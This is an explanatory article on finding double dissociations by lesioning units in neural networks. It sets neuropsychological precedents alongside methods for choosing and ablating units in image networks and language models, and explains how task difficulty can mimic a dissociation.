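# Double dissociations found by ablating units in deep neural networks

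## What a double dissociation is and how a network is lesioned

A double dissociation occurs when one injury takes away ability A but largely spares ability B, and a different injury does the reverse. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named the pattern in 1955, and neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have since used it as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

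Researchers now look for the same pattern in artificial neural networks. They switch off some of a trained network's units and test whether the network loses one ability but keeps another. A unit is a single number in the network's internal state, which the network computes anew for each input. Switching off a unit, also called ablating or lesioning it, means replacing that number with zero or another value that carries no information about the current input. Most of this work studies networks that recognise images and large language models, which generate text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time.

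In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network that modelled reading, and it made errors like those of deep dyslexia, in which a reader replaces a word with another of related meaning. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, point out that researchers of that period engineered their networks to imitate particular human deficits. Modern image networks have no part designed for faces, and language models have none designed for grammar, so if a lesion in one of them causes a selective loss, the specialization behind it came from training.

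### The pattern and the argument from it

Suppose an intact network gets 90% of answers right on both a face-recognition test and an object-naming test. An experimenter makes one lesion, restores the network, and then makes a different lesion. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| After lesion 1 | 45% | 87% |
| After lesion 2 | 86% | 50% |

The top row alone shows a single dissociation, because lesion 1 halves the face score and barely changes the object score. Both rows together show a double dissociation. The spared ability need not be perfect. Neuropsychologists call a dissociation classical when the patient's better score stays in the normal range. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* also uses the term strong dissociation for patients who score below healthy people on both tasks but much further below on one.

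In Teuber's example, damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, that might mean only that sight is the more fragile of two abilities housed in the same place. So Teuber also wanted the equivalent of the table's second row, a patient with damage elsewhere who had lost touch discrimination and kept sight. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010) lays out the inference in *Double Dissociation*, and it also applies to the table. The poor face score after lesion 1 is evidence that face recognition needs something that lesion 1 removed. The good face score after lesion 2 is evidence that lesion 2 left that something intact. The poor object score after lesion 2 is evidence against the idea that object naming survives any damage, although differences in task difficulty can produce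 the whole pattern under some conditions.

Teuber overstated the case when he called the double form "conclusive proof" of specific function. Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator, replied that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty and that the argument is pragmatic, "but no less valuable for that". Davies similarly argues that a double dissociation supports separate components when they explain it better than rival theories do, which is how evidence supports theories anywhere in science.

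Two patients with memory impairments illustrate a double dissociation. In the dominant model of the 1960s, memories passed through a short-term store before reaching the long-term one. Patient HM fitted this model, because after surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobes he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to memory. Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice then described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits he heard but learned new material at a normal rate. Shallice recalled telling Warrington, when she first suggested such a case, that it "was theoretically impossible", as it was under the dominant model. Psychologists moved towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

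### Two precedents from patients

Brain damage can impair face recognition while sparing object recognition, and it can do the reverse. *Are faces special?* (Riddoch, Johnston and colleagues, 2008) describes F.B., a former store detective with damage to the right side of her brain. She could name none of 30 famous people from photographs, although her husband confirmed that she knew them all. On a standard memory test she recognised 49 of 50 words but only 21 of 50 faces, which is chance level. Her object recognition was intact, even for fine distinctions within a category.

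CK had the reverse problem after a road accident. *What is special about face recognition?* (Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann, 1997) reports nineteen experiments with him. He mistook a pen in a marble stand for a trophy and scored at chance on aircraft, which he had once known well. Yet he identified 66 famous faces in one set of photographs and 53 in another. Healthy participants averaged 54 on each set. Researchers still dispute how often prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition, leaves object recognition entirely intact, and Albonico and Barton (2019), in *Progress in perceptual research*, list the question among the open issues. Riddoch and colleagues themselves note that earlier reports of pure cases often left out the harder test of telling similar objects apart.

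The other precedent is the separation of language from reasoning. People with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to produce or understand language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect, according to the review *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank et al., 2024). On its own, this is a single dissociation, with language lost and reasoning spared. The review also cites brain imaging of healthy people, whose language areas respond when they read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or logic.

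### The parts that experimenters remove

A convolutional network, the classic design for recognising images, is a stack of layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights that the network applies at every position of the layer's input, and its output is high wherever the pattern it detects is present. Filters in the lowest layers tend to detect edges and patches of colour. Filters in higher layers combine the outputs of the layer below to detect textures, parts and eventually whole objects. The last few layers usually drop the grid of positions, and each of their units draws on the entire image.

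A filter performs the same computation everywhere in the image, so experimenters remove it as a whole. A layer of 512 filters, each applied at 14 by 14 positions, outputs about 100,000 numbers, and deleting one filter sets 196 of them to zero. Deleting a whole layer is rarely informative in a plain network of this kind. Each layer gets its input only from the layer below, so the network can no longer recognize either faces or objects. A selective lesion therefore has to remove some filters in a layer and leave the rest working.

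Language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. With some rescaling steps left out, a block turns the vectors *x* into *z* like this:

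*y* = *x* + attention(*x*)

*z* = *y* + feed-forward(*y*)

Because each part of a block adds its output to the vectors, an experimenter can delete an entire attention or feed-forward part and the vectors still reach the next block, missing only that part's contribution. A transformer therefore tolerates damage that would stop a plain convolutional network, and the more blocks it has, the less it may depend on any one of them. Roll and colleagues produced many aphasia-like symptoms by damaging single layers in models of about one billion parameters (learned weights). In a model of seven billion, damaging a single layer had no detectable effect, and symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once.

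Attention moves information between tokens, and each block of the model has several attention heads that do this in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The match between the query and a key determines how much weight that key's token gets. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and an output matrix writes the result back to the current token's representation. Ablating a head removes one of these channels for moving information between tokens.

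The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. An "up" matrix expands the vector into a larger set of neurons. In many recent models, a "gate" matrix scales each neuron's activity. A "down" matrix then writes the neurons' combined contribution back into the vector. These neurons are the closest thing in a transformer to the units of older networks, and many ablation studies count and remove them individually.

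Other studies lesion block outputs, the vectors that leave each block, and count each entry of the vector as a unit. Unlike zeroing a head or a neuron, zeroing one of these entries removes a little of what many components contributed, because every earlier block may have added to it. Roll and colleagues damaged the weights instead. They picked one of seven matrices in one layer (query, key, value and output for attention; up, gate and down for the feed-forward part) and set a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of its entries to zero. A claim that a lesion of "1% of units" had some effect means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as a unit.

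### What is easier than in patients, and what is not

Researchers can't choose where a stroke or accident damages the brain, and *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) lists the problems this causes. Strokes follow the arteries, so they damage some regions often and others, such as the back of the cortex, seldom. Lesions don't follow the borders between functional areas. Patients have different medical histories, and researchers usually meet them weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganised. The site of CK's damage is almost unknown, since his scans showed only a hint of thinning on both sides. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition, as Davies points out, and the pairing of F.B. with CK could hardly meet it.

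In a network, the experimenter knows exactly which units are gone, so researchers can count the units two lesions share and compare that count with chance. If two lesions remove *m* and *n* of a model's *N* heads at random, they should share about *m* × *n* / *N* heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such counts for lesions that target the speech patterns of Broca's aphasia (halting) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but confused). In one model, a single-head Wernicke lesion lay entirely inside a Broca lesion of 578 heads, which the two sets of symptoms alone would not have shown.

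An experimenter can also compare a lesioned network with the same network intact. Neuropsychologists have no scores for F.B. or CK from before their injuries, so they must rely on healthy people of similar age and education. They must also assume that different people's minds share one architecture, because otherwise a difference between two patients would not be evidence about how either mind is organized. An experimenter can give both lesions to the same network, undo each of them, and repeat the test as often as needed, with no relearning in between because the weights stay fixed. Control lesions take almost no extra effort. The experiments in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) removed between 0.5% and 2% of a model's units and compared each result with the intact model and with random lesions of the same size. The targeted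 lesions did more harm than the random ones. Experimenters can also make many lesions easily. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models and scored 112,426 pieces of output.

A double dissociation separates the two abilities tested but does not show what else the units do. Teuber could contrast sight with touch, but he had no evidence on whether temporal-lobe damage also affected the recognition of sound patterns, so he could not say that the region served vision alone. Likewise, units that matter for recognizing faces but not objects may also matter for reading, or for a task that no one thought to test.

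Researchers also cannot test every possible lesion. The one-billion-parameter Llama model that Roll and colleagues used has 16 layers of 32 heads, which makes 512 heads, 130,816 pairs of heads and more than 22 million triples. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* notes that lesion research has mostly removed one element at a time. This misses any ability that two components can each support alone, because removing either one changes nothing. Searching for a selective lesion risks false positives instead, because among so many candidates some will look selective on a small test by chance.

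A lesion can also push a network into internal states that never occurred during training. Roll and colleagues raise this concern about their own work and treat each result as a stress test of the damaged model, which may not reveal what the ablated part normally does.

A reported pair of losses in a network may really be selective, or it may reflect how the researchers picked the units, matched the tasks and made the lesions. Even if the losses are selective, separate modules are only one possible explanation. Shallice's example is two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field: one sees at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. They form a perfect double dissociation, but no one would conclude that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. Conversely, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*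 describes a simple electrical system that researchers lesioned systematically, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules. A more modest reading of a real double dissociation is functional specialization, meaning that some units matter more for one ability than for others, wherever they lie in the network.

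## How units are chosen and switched off

Researchers need a rule for choosing which units to remove because there are too many combinations to test them all. Most rules give each unit a score for the ability being studied and remove the highest-scoring units. Some scores measure how differently a unit responds to two kinds of input, and others measure how much worse the network performs without it, so two rules can pick different units from the same network. Researchers also have to choose a value to replace each removed unit's activity, and that choice affects how much damage the lesion does.

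### Localizers

The exact location of the brain's language areas varies slightly from person to person, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a localizer, a fixed contrast between two sets of stimuli. The person reads sentences and strings of non-words in a scanner, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used the same contrast on language models in *The LLM Language Network*.

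They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, all from a brain-imaging experiment. Their unit is one entry of the vector that leaves a transformer block, which they read at the last token. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 entries, so it has 131,072 such units. Each unit yields 240 numbers for the sentences and 240 for the non-words, and a Welch's t-test condenses these into one score:

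*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the unit's mean activity on sentences and on non-words, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of stimuli. The denominator estimates how much the gap between the two means would vary across sets of stimuli. Welch's version of the test allows the unit's activity to vary more in one condition than in the other. Three invented units, each with 240 stimuli per condition, illustrate the score.

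| Unit | Sentences, mean (s.d.) | Non-words, mean (s.d.) | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.4) | 6.4 |
| B | 5.0 (6.0) | 4.0 (8.0) | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.4) | −11.0 |

For unit A, *t* is 0.3 / √(0.36/240 + 0.16/240) = 6.4. Unit B has a gap more than three times as large, but its activity varies so much that the gap could easily be due to chance. Unit C distinguishes the two conditions best, but it responds more strongly to non-words, so its score is negative and it is not selected. The experimenter sorts all the units by *t* and selects the top *k*. AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned between 0.125% and 1% of each model's units, and 1% of Llama-3-8B is 1,311 units. For comparison, they lesioned the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three different draws.

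A ranking of this kind always returns *k* units, whether or not the model has any that specialise in language. If all 131,072 scores were noise, about 1,311 would still pass a one-sided test at the 1% level, as many as the top 1% contains. The selected units will therefore always look selective on the stimuli used to pick them, and testing whether they really are requires new stimuli or a lesion.

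The contrast also determines what the units are selective for. Sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, which strings of non-words lack, so a unit that responded only to familiar words would still be selected. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore also recorded the chosen units' responses to scrambled lists of real words, which have no grammar, and to nonsense sentences with invented content words, which have grammar but little vocabulary.

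They built two other localizers in the same way. The one for reasoning contrasts hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and the one for reasoning about other minds contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. The second localizer has only ten stories of each kind. Neuroscientists find that ten are enough to locate the relevant areas in a brain, but they may not be enough to rank more than 100,000 units.

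### Ranking filters by the loss they cause

Another approach is to remove each unit in turn and see how much the network suffers. The usual yardstick is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives little probability to the right answers. For filter *i* and a batch of face images, the score is

rise in loss = loss without filter *i* − loss of the intact network

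Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, ranked the filters in a network that they had trained on both faces and objects. They removed each filter in turn, measured the loss on one of the two tasks, and put the filter back. They then dropped the group of filters whose removal had raised the loss most. With that group gone, they scored the remaining filters again on new batches of images and repeated the cycle. Running the procedure once for each task gives two rankings, and so two lesions to compare.

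Repeating the ranking after each round of removals helps to find filters that can stand in for each other, which single lesions miss. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 0.50 on faces, and the loss rises to 0.80 without filter 7, 0.52 without filter 12, and 0.54 without filter 30. Filter 7 clearly matters, while filters 12 and 30 look dispensable, but those two may detect nearly the same feature. If filter 30 is removed in an early round, removing filter 12 in the next may raise the loss by 0.25, and filter 12 will then rank high. If neither ever ranks high enough to be removed, the procedure misses both.

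A filter that ranks high for faces is not necessarily specific to faces. Removing a filter that detects edges, or anything else that every image requires, raises the loss on both faces and objects. The ranking reflects only the loss on faces, so the experimenter applies the same lesion and tests objects separately.

The method is also slow because a layer of 512 filters requires 512 separate lesions in every round. That is manageable for one layer of an image network, but a large language model has over a million feed-forward neurons.

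### Attribution patching

Attribution patching saves computation by estimating the effect of each lesion without making it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They scored feed-forward neurons at the input to the "down" matrix. The top 0.1% was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

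The method needs pairs of inputs that are nearly identical but have different right answers. One of their examples is subject-verb agreement. The original input is "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the altered input is "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The experimenter runs the model on both and records every neuron's activity each time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" therefore measures how strongly the model prefers the plural verb. Calculus then gives the gradient of this preference for each neuron, which is the rate at which the preference would change if that neuron's activity changed slightly. The neuron's score is

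score = (activity on the original input − activity on the altered input) × gradient of the preference

The table shows what three neurons might contribute. The numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Activity on "keys" | Activity on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| R | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Neurons P and Q both detect whether the subject is plural, but only P affects the choice of verb, so only P gets a high score. Neuron R strongly affects the choice of verb, but its activity is the same in both sentences, so it can't distinguish them.

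The formula multiplies the size of a change by the effect per unit of change, the usual way to estimate the result of a small change. One run on each input and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, give the scores of all the neurons together. The estimate is wrong when the change is large and the effect isn't proportional to it. Neuron P's activity differs by 2.5 between the two sentences, so at 0.4 per unit the estimated effect is 1.0. If the effect levelled off after the first unit of change, the true effect would be 0.4. Han and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the method comes close to the best available, but they still tested the neurons they chose by replacing those neurons' activity.

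Han and colleagues ranked neurons using only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly and both had the same number of tokens, so that each position in one input had a counterpart in the other. They added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and considered only neurons with positive totals, whose activity on the original input favours the right answer. Because they computed the scores at the last token before the answer, a neuron that registers the plural at "keys" gets no credit if it is inactive at that last token, even if attention carries its signal there.

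Attribution patching also selects units more narrowly than a localizer does. One arithmetic pair compares 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and the neurons that score highly carry the difference between those two sums. A localizer that compared sums with ordinary sentences would pick out units that respond to arithmetic in general, including any that respond only to the presence of digits.

### Selective units and important units

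Selectivity describes what a unit responds to, and importance describes what the network can no longer do as well when the unit is removed. The two often go together, but not always. A face-selective unit may have no influence on the answer because later layers don't use its output, as with neuron Q, or removing it may do no harm because other units carry the same information. Conversely, a unit that responds equally to faces and objects may matter only for faces, if only the part of the network that identifies faces uses its output. Dobs and colleagues ranked filters by selectivity and by loss, and found selectivity less informative.

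Selectivity can even arise without learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an influential early image network, and found units in its last convolutional layer that responded selectively to faces when compared with 15 other classes of image. A count of face-selective units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of what training did, unless it is compared with the count in an untrained one.

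A direction in a network's internal state, meaning a weighted combination of its units, can track a signal closely without the network needing it, so correlation alone does not show which directions are essential. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) demonstrates this in ten small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and keep an internal state of 256 numbers between steps. Each network was trained to report either motion or colour from noisy evidence about both, with a cue for which to report. The single direction that best tracked the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variance, and the best one for colour accounted for 76%. The direction for the cue tracked it almost perfectly. Yet removing any one of these three directions at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

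Choosing units by importance isn't always the best method. If researchers remove the filters whose loss hurts face recognition most, face recognition will almost certainly suffer, and the only open question is whether object recognition survives. If they instead choose units that respond selectively to faces, the lesion could have no effect, so a drop in face recognition is itself a finding. A localizer also picks units independently of the later test, which makes it easier to compare models with each other and with brains. AlKhamissi and colleagues give this as a reason for using one.

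### Choosing units on one set of data and testing on another

Searching many units for the one with the largest effect can produce large false positives. Suppose that no filter in a layer of 512 matters more for faces than any other, but that accuracy measured on a small batch of images varies between lesions with a standard deviation of two points. The worst lesion will seem to lower accuracy by about six points, because the most extreme of 512 random draws usually lies about three standard deviations from the average. If the experimenter reports the result on the same images, the layer will appear to have a face filter, but the six-point drop will disappear on new images.

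If an experimenter chooses and tests a pair of lesions on the same items, the results could look like a double dissociation even in a network with no specialization. The face lesion would contain the filters whose removal happened to hurt performance on the faces in that batch, and the object lesion those whose removal happened to hurt performance on the objects.

The simplest safeguard is to test the lesion on new items of the same kind. Saha and colleagues tested their lesioned recurrent networks on 500 held-out trials per task. Han and colleagues went further and always tested a lesion on a different task from the one used to select the neurons. For example, they tested the neurons they found with subject-verb agreement on other language tasks and on tasks in arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Their 46 tasks gave 2,070 ordered pairs, excluding the 46 cases in which a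 task would be tested on its own neurons, since those would show an effect trivially. This design is more informative because neurons that matter for one grammatical rule might not have mattered for any other.

An experimenter who tries many lesion sizes and reports the one with the cleanest dissociation is choosing the size and testing it on the same data. Reporting results for several sizes avoids this. When Han and colleagues raised the share of neurons they removed from one model from 0.05% to 5%, the ratio of damage on tasks in the same domain to damage elsewhere fell from about 13 to less than three. The damage was still selective, but the degree of selectivity depended heavily on the lesion size.

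### What to put in place of a unit's activity

Researchers traditionally ablate a unit by setting its activity to zero. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, for example, does this to the face-selective and scene-selective units of an image network. Zero is an ordinary value in a network whose units are often silent. But if a unit's activity normally stays between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the unfamiliar input could lower performance for reasons unrelated to the information the unit carried. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding zeros.

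Replacing a unit's activity with its average over many inputs removes the information about the current input but keeps the unit at its usual level. The unit above would stay at about 5 for every input. However, the average may be a value the unit never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half. Replacing a thousand units with their averages at once can also produce a combination that no real input would. The experimenter also has to decide which inputs to average over, since a unit's mean on news articles may differ from its mean on equations.

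In altered-input replacement, the method that Han and colleagues preferred, the experimenter gives each chosen neuron the activity it would have had on the other input in the pair. The model receives "The keys on the table", but its chosen neurons take the values they would have on "The key on the table". Each value is one that the neuron takes on a real input, although the combination may never occur naturally. The lesion removes information and also supplies wrong information, which pushes the model towards "is".

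Altered-input replacement partly builds in the sparing of other abilities that a double dissociation requires, because it only changes neurons that respond to the particular contrast under test. Suppose an experimenter selects neurons with the agreement task, then tests addition by giving them the values they would have had on 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. The replacement doesn't change a neuron whose activity is the same on both sums, so this "lesion" cannot harm addition. That is correct if the neuron has nothing to do with arithmetic. But the replacement also leaves unchanged any neuron that addition needs in the same way for every sum, such as one that tracks whether the text is a sum at all, even though zeroing that neuron might ruin the answer.

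The selection step has the same limitation. Neuron R was equally active on "keys" and "key", so attribution patching gives it a score of zero and it is never included in a lesion. Even if it were, replacing its activation would change nothing, because both values are 2.0. Selection and ablation therefore both miss neurons that a task relies on but that are equally active on both inputs.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three replacements on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell in the table below gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain as the chosen neurons, then on tasks in the other domains.

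| Source of the lesioned neurons | Altered input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

If the altered inputs had been hiding damage, zeroing the neurons should have hurt the other domains more. It did for language neurons, but only by 0.3 points, and for the three kinds of reasoning neurons it hurt them less. The sparing of other domains is therefore not just a product of the method, at least in this model.

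The damage within each domain, however, falls steeply when zeros or means replace the values from altered inputs. For formal reasoning it drops from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros, and for social reasoning it drops to under two points with either replacement. Much of the large effect in the main experiment came from giving the neurons misleading values. The model performs much better when they are merely silenced, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. The zero and mean columns are therefore better for judging how much a model needs a set of neurons, while the altered inputs are better for finding neurons that can sway an answer.

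### Directions spread over many units

All these procedures remove units. However, an ability could depend on a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many units. In that case, removing any set of units would not separate it from related abilities. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility.

Two units are enough to see how it could happen. Suppose a network stores a face signal *f* and an object signal *o* in them like this:

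unit 1 = *f* + *o*

unit 2 = *f* − *o*

Later layers can recover both signals, since half the sum of the units is the face signal *f* and half their difference is the object signal *o*. If *f* is 3 and *o* is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. Zeroing unit 1 leaves 0 and 2, which changes the face signal to 1 and the object signal to −1, so both abilities suffer. Zeroing unit 2 also damages both. An experimenter who ablated only individual units would conclude that the two abilities are inseparable. But setting the sum to zero without changing the difference leaves the units at 1 and −1, which removes the face signal and keeps the object signal at 1.

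In that example, the face and object directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes separates them. If instead unit 1 holds *f* + *o* and unit 2 holds only *o*, no pair of perpendicular axes separates the two signals. A more general transformation still does, because subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves *f*.

Saha and colleagues use these cases to define three levels of separation. At the strictest, the two abilities use different units. At the next, they use different directions after a rotation. At the loosest, some invertible linear map separates them, with a limit on how much it may stretch some directions relative to others. In each case a matrix *Q* turns the network's internal state *h* into new coordinates:

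*z* = *Q* *h*

The new coordinates fall into a block, or subspace, for task A, another for task B, and a remainder. To remove the block for task A, the experimenter sets its coordinates to zero and uses the inverse of *Q* to convert the result back into ordinary unit activity. The network then continues its computation with this altered activity.

Finding *Q* requires a separate optimization. For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues adjusted *Q* until a simple linear readout could perform task A from the first block alone and task B from the second. They summarised the lesions with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the result is negative. For the invented face and object network that began at 90%, the intended losses were 45 and 40 points and the unintended losses were 3 and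 4, so the index is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36.

Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 tasks from research on animal and human cognition. They compared two tasks that seem to share nothing, pointing away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained networks with two activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their total input. Softplus outputs are always positive, and tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1.

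| Removed | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, chosen by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, 30% of units looked specialised by the usual measure, meaning that their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. Lesioning units on that basis damaged the wrong task so much that the index was zero, and an automated search for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, where 74% of units looked specialised, lesioning units gave a clear double dissociation.

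A flexible enough map could produce a dissociation in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on the networks for motion and colour. In these networks, separating units or rotating the axes gave an index near zero, and a general linear map gave about 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions gave 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01. The index also stayed low for pairs of tasks that share a computation. For a comparison task and the same task with a delay, for example, it never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. The method therefore appears to need some existing separation in the network.

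The same index value can mean different things in different networks. The motion and colour networks choose between two options and are about 87% accurate, so a lesion that reduces them to chance lowers accuracy by about 37 points. An index of 0.26 is therefore close to the highest they can reasonably reach. It would be modest in the 11-task networks, which start above 95% accuracy and have far more possible answers.

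In image networks and language models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for content and style in pictures, and for grammar and meaning in sentences. They judged each subspace by which inputs it places close together. In Swin Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. When they sorted individual units into two groups instead, the ratio was 1.1. Shuffling the labels brought the ratio back to about 1. The abstract also describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but Saha and colleagues did not remove a subspace from the image or language models and test what the model could still do. They name that experiment as the next step, such as removing the content subspace to see whether object recognition fails while texture judgements remain intact.

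## How task difficulty can imitate a double dissociation

Even a carefully chosen lesion can mislead if damage of any kind impairs one task more easily than the other. This difficulty confound is easiest to see with a single lesion. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Both activities use the knee, but running fails first because it demands more of the joint.

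Davies discusses an older case. Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any area, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, while its ability to run a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore impair one ability and spare the other, although no area was devoted to complex mazes.

Teuber's remedy, a second lesion with the opposite effect, works when that lesion spares the ability that the first one destroyed. But Malharin and colleagues note that researchers often also treat a weaker pattern as potentially strong evidence for separate modules. In this pattern, each lesion harms both tasks but harms a different one much more. Differences in task difficulty can produce this pattern without any specialization.

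### Two opposite losses from one resource

Suppose a network uses the same set of units for two tasks and gets 90% right on each. Task A has two possible answers and task B has ten, so guessing would get 50% right on A and 10% on B. The table gives invented accuracies as lesions remove more of the shared units.

| Shared units left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (intact) | 90% | 90% |
| 70% (mild lesion) | 60% | 85% |
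| 45% | 52% | 60% |
| 20% (severe lesion) | 50% | 20% |

The mild lesion lowers A by 30 points and B by only 5. The severe lesion lowers A by 40 points and B by 70. The severe lesion is worse on both tasks, and the amount of one shared resource explains every number in the table. The results can still look like a double dissociation, because the mild lesion harms A more than B and the severe lesion harms B more than A.

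The apparent double dissociation depends on how accuracy on each task declines as more units are ablated. Task A requires nearly all the units, so its accuracy falls early and then levels off at 50%, the rate for guessing. Task B can be done with far fewer units, so its accuracy holds up until few are left and then collapses. At some point between the mild and the severe lesion, the drop in accuracy on B becomes larger than the drop on A.

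Real networks behave like this too. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units to turn one pattern into another. Most patterns were regular, meaning they followed a consistent rule, and a few were irregular and had to be learned one by one. Some patterns of each kind appeared 20 times as often in training as the others. The network learned regular patterns faster because the weight changes for one also helped with the others, and it learned frequent patterns faster because it trained on them more often.

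The patterns that the network learned first were generally the last it lost. Regular patterns outlasted irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent patterns outlasted rare ones of the same kind. Bullinaria then compared rare regular patterns with frequent irregular ones, so that regularity favored one group and frequency favored the other. As Bullinaria weakened all the connections together, a smooth approximation of removing them at random, the performance curves for the two groups crossed. Which group suffered more therefore depended on the amount of damage, even though the same hidden units handled both.

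This matters for larger models because training seldom gives two abilities equal practice. Virginia Marchman's earlier simulation of how people learn the past tense of English verbs seemed to show that damage impairs regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria points out that Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, so the result was an effect of frequency. A network trained on many more photographs of objects than of faces could lose face recognition first for the same reason.

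### A stricter test

A better test compares performance on each task across the two lesions. The network must do worse on task A after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, and the reverse must hold for task B. The invented network fails this test because it scores 60% on A after the mild lesion and 50% after the severe one. The face and object results in the first section's table pass, because accuracy on faces is 45% after lesion 1 and 86% after lesion 2, while accuracy on objects is 87% and 50%. Bullinaria, following Shallice, calls a double dissociation that fails this test a possible resource artefact.

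Suppose that both tasks draw on one resource and that losing more of it never improves either task. If A is worse after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, then lesion 1 must have left less of the resource, so B cannot be better after lesion 1. A pair of lesions that passes the test therefore contradicts the assumption of one resource, whatever the shapes of the two curves and however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

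A network can be specialized and still fail the test. Suppose that lesion 1 removes units that matter mainly for A, and lesion 2 removes so many units that matter mainly for B that performance on A also collapses. Lesion 2 will then impair both tasks more than lesion 1 does, and the experimenter will miss a real difference between the two sets of units. The experimenter can address this by trying a smaller version of lesion 2.

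The argument also assumes that the two lesions damage the resource in the same way. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) note that modellers have damaged networks by removing units, removing connections, adding noise and scaling weights, and have often assumed that these methods have equivalent effects. In Bullinaria's simulations, however, the type of damage affected how fast regular and irregular patterns declined relative to each other. Bullinaria concludes that damage spread across one network without modules can produce a double dissociation between frequent irregular and rare regular patterns that passes the stricter test. An experimenter should therefore use the same method for both lesions. Zeroing the units for one and substituting average values for the other would leave open the possibility that the difference in method produced the dissociation.

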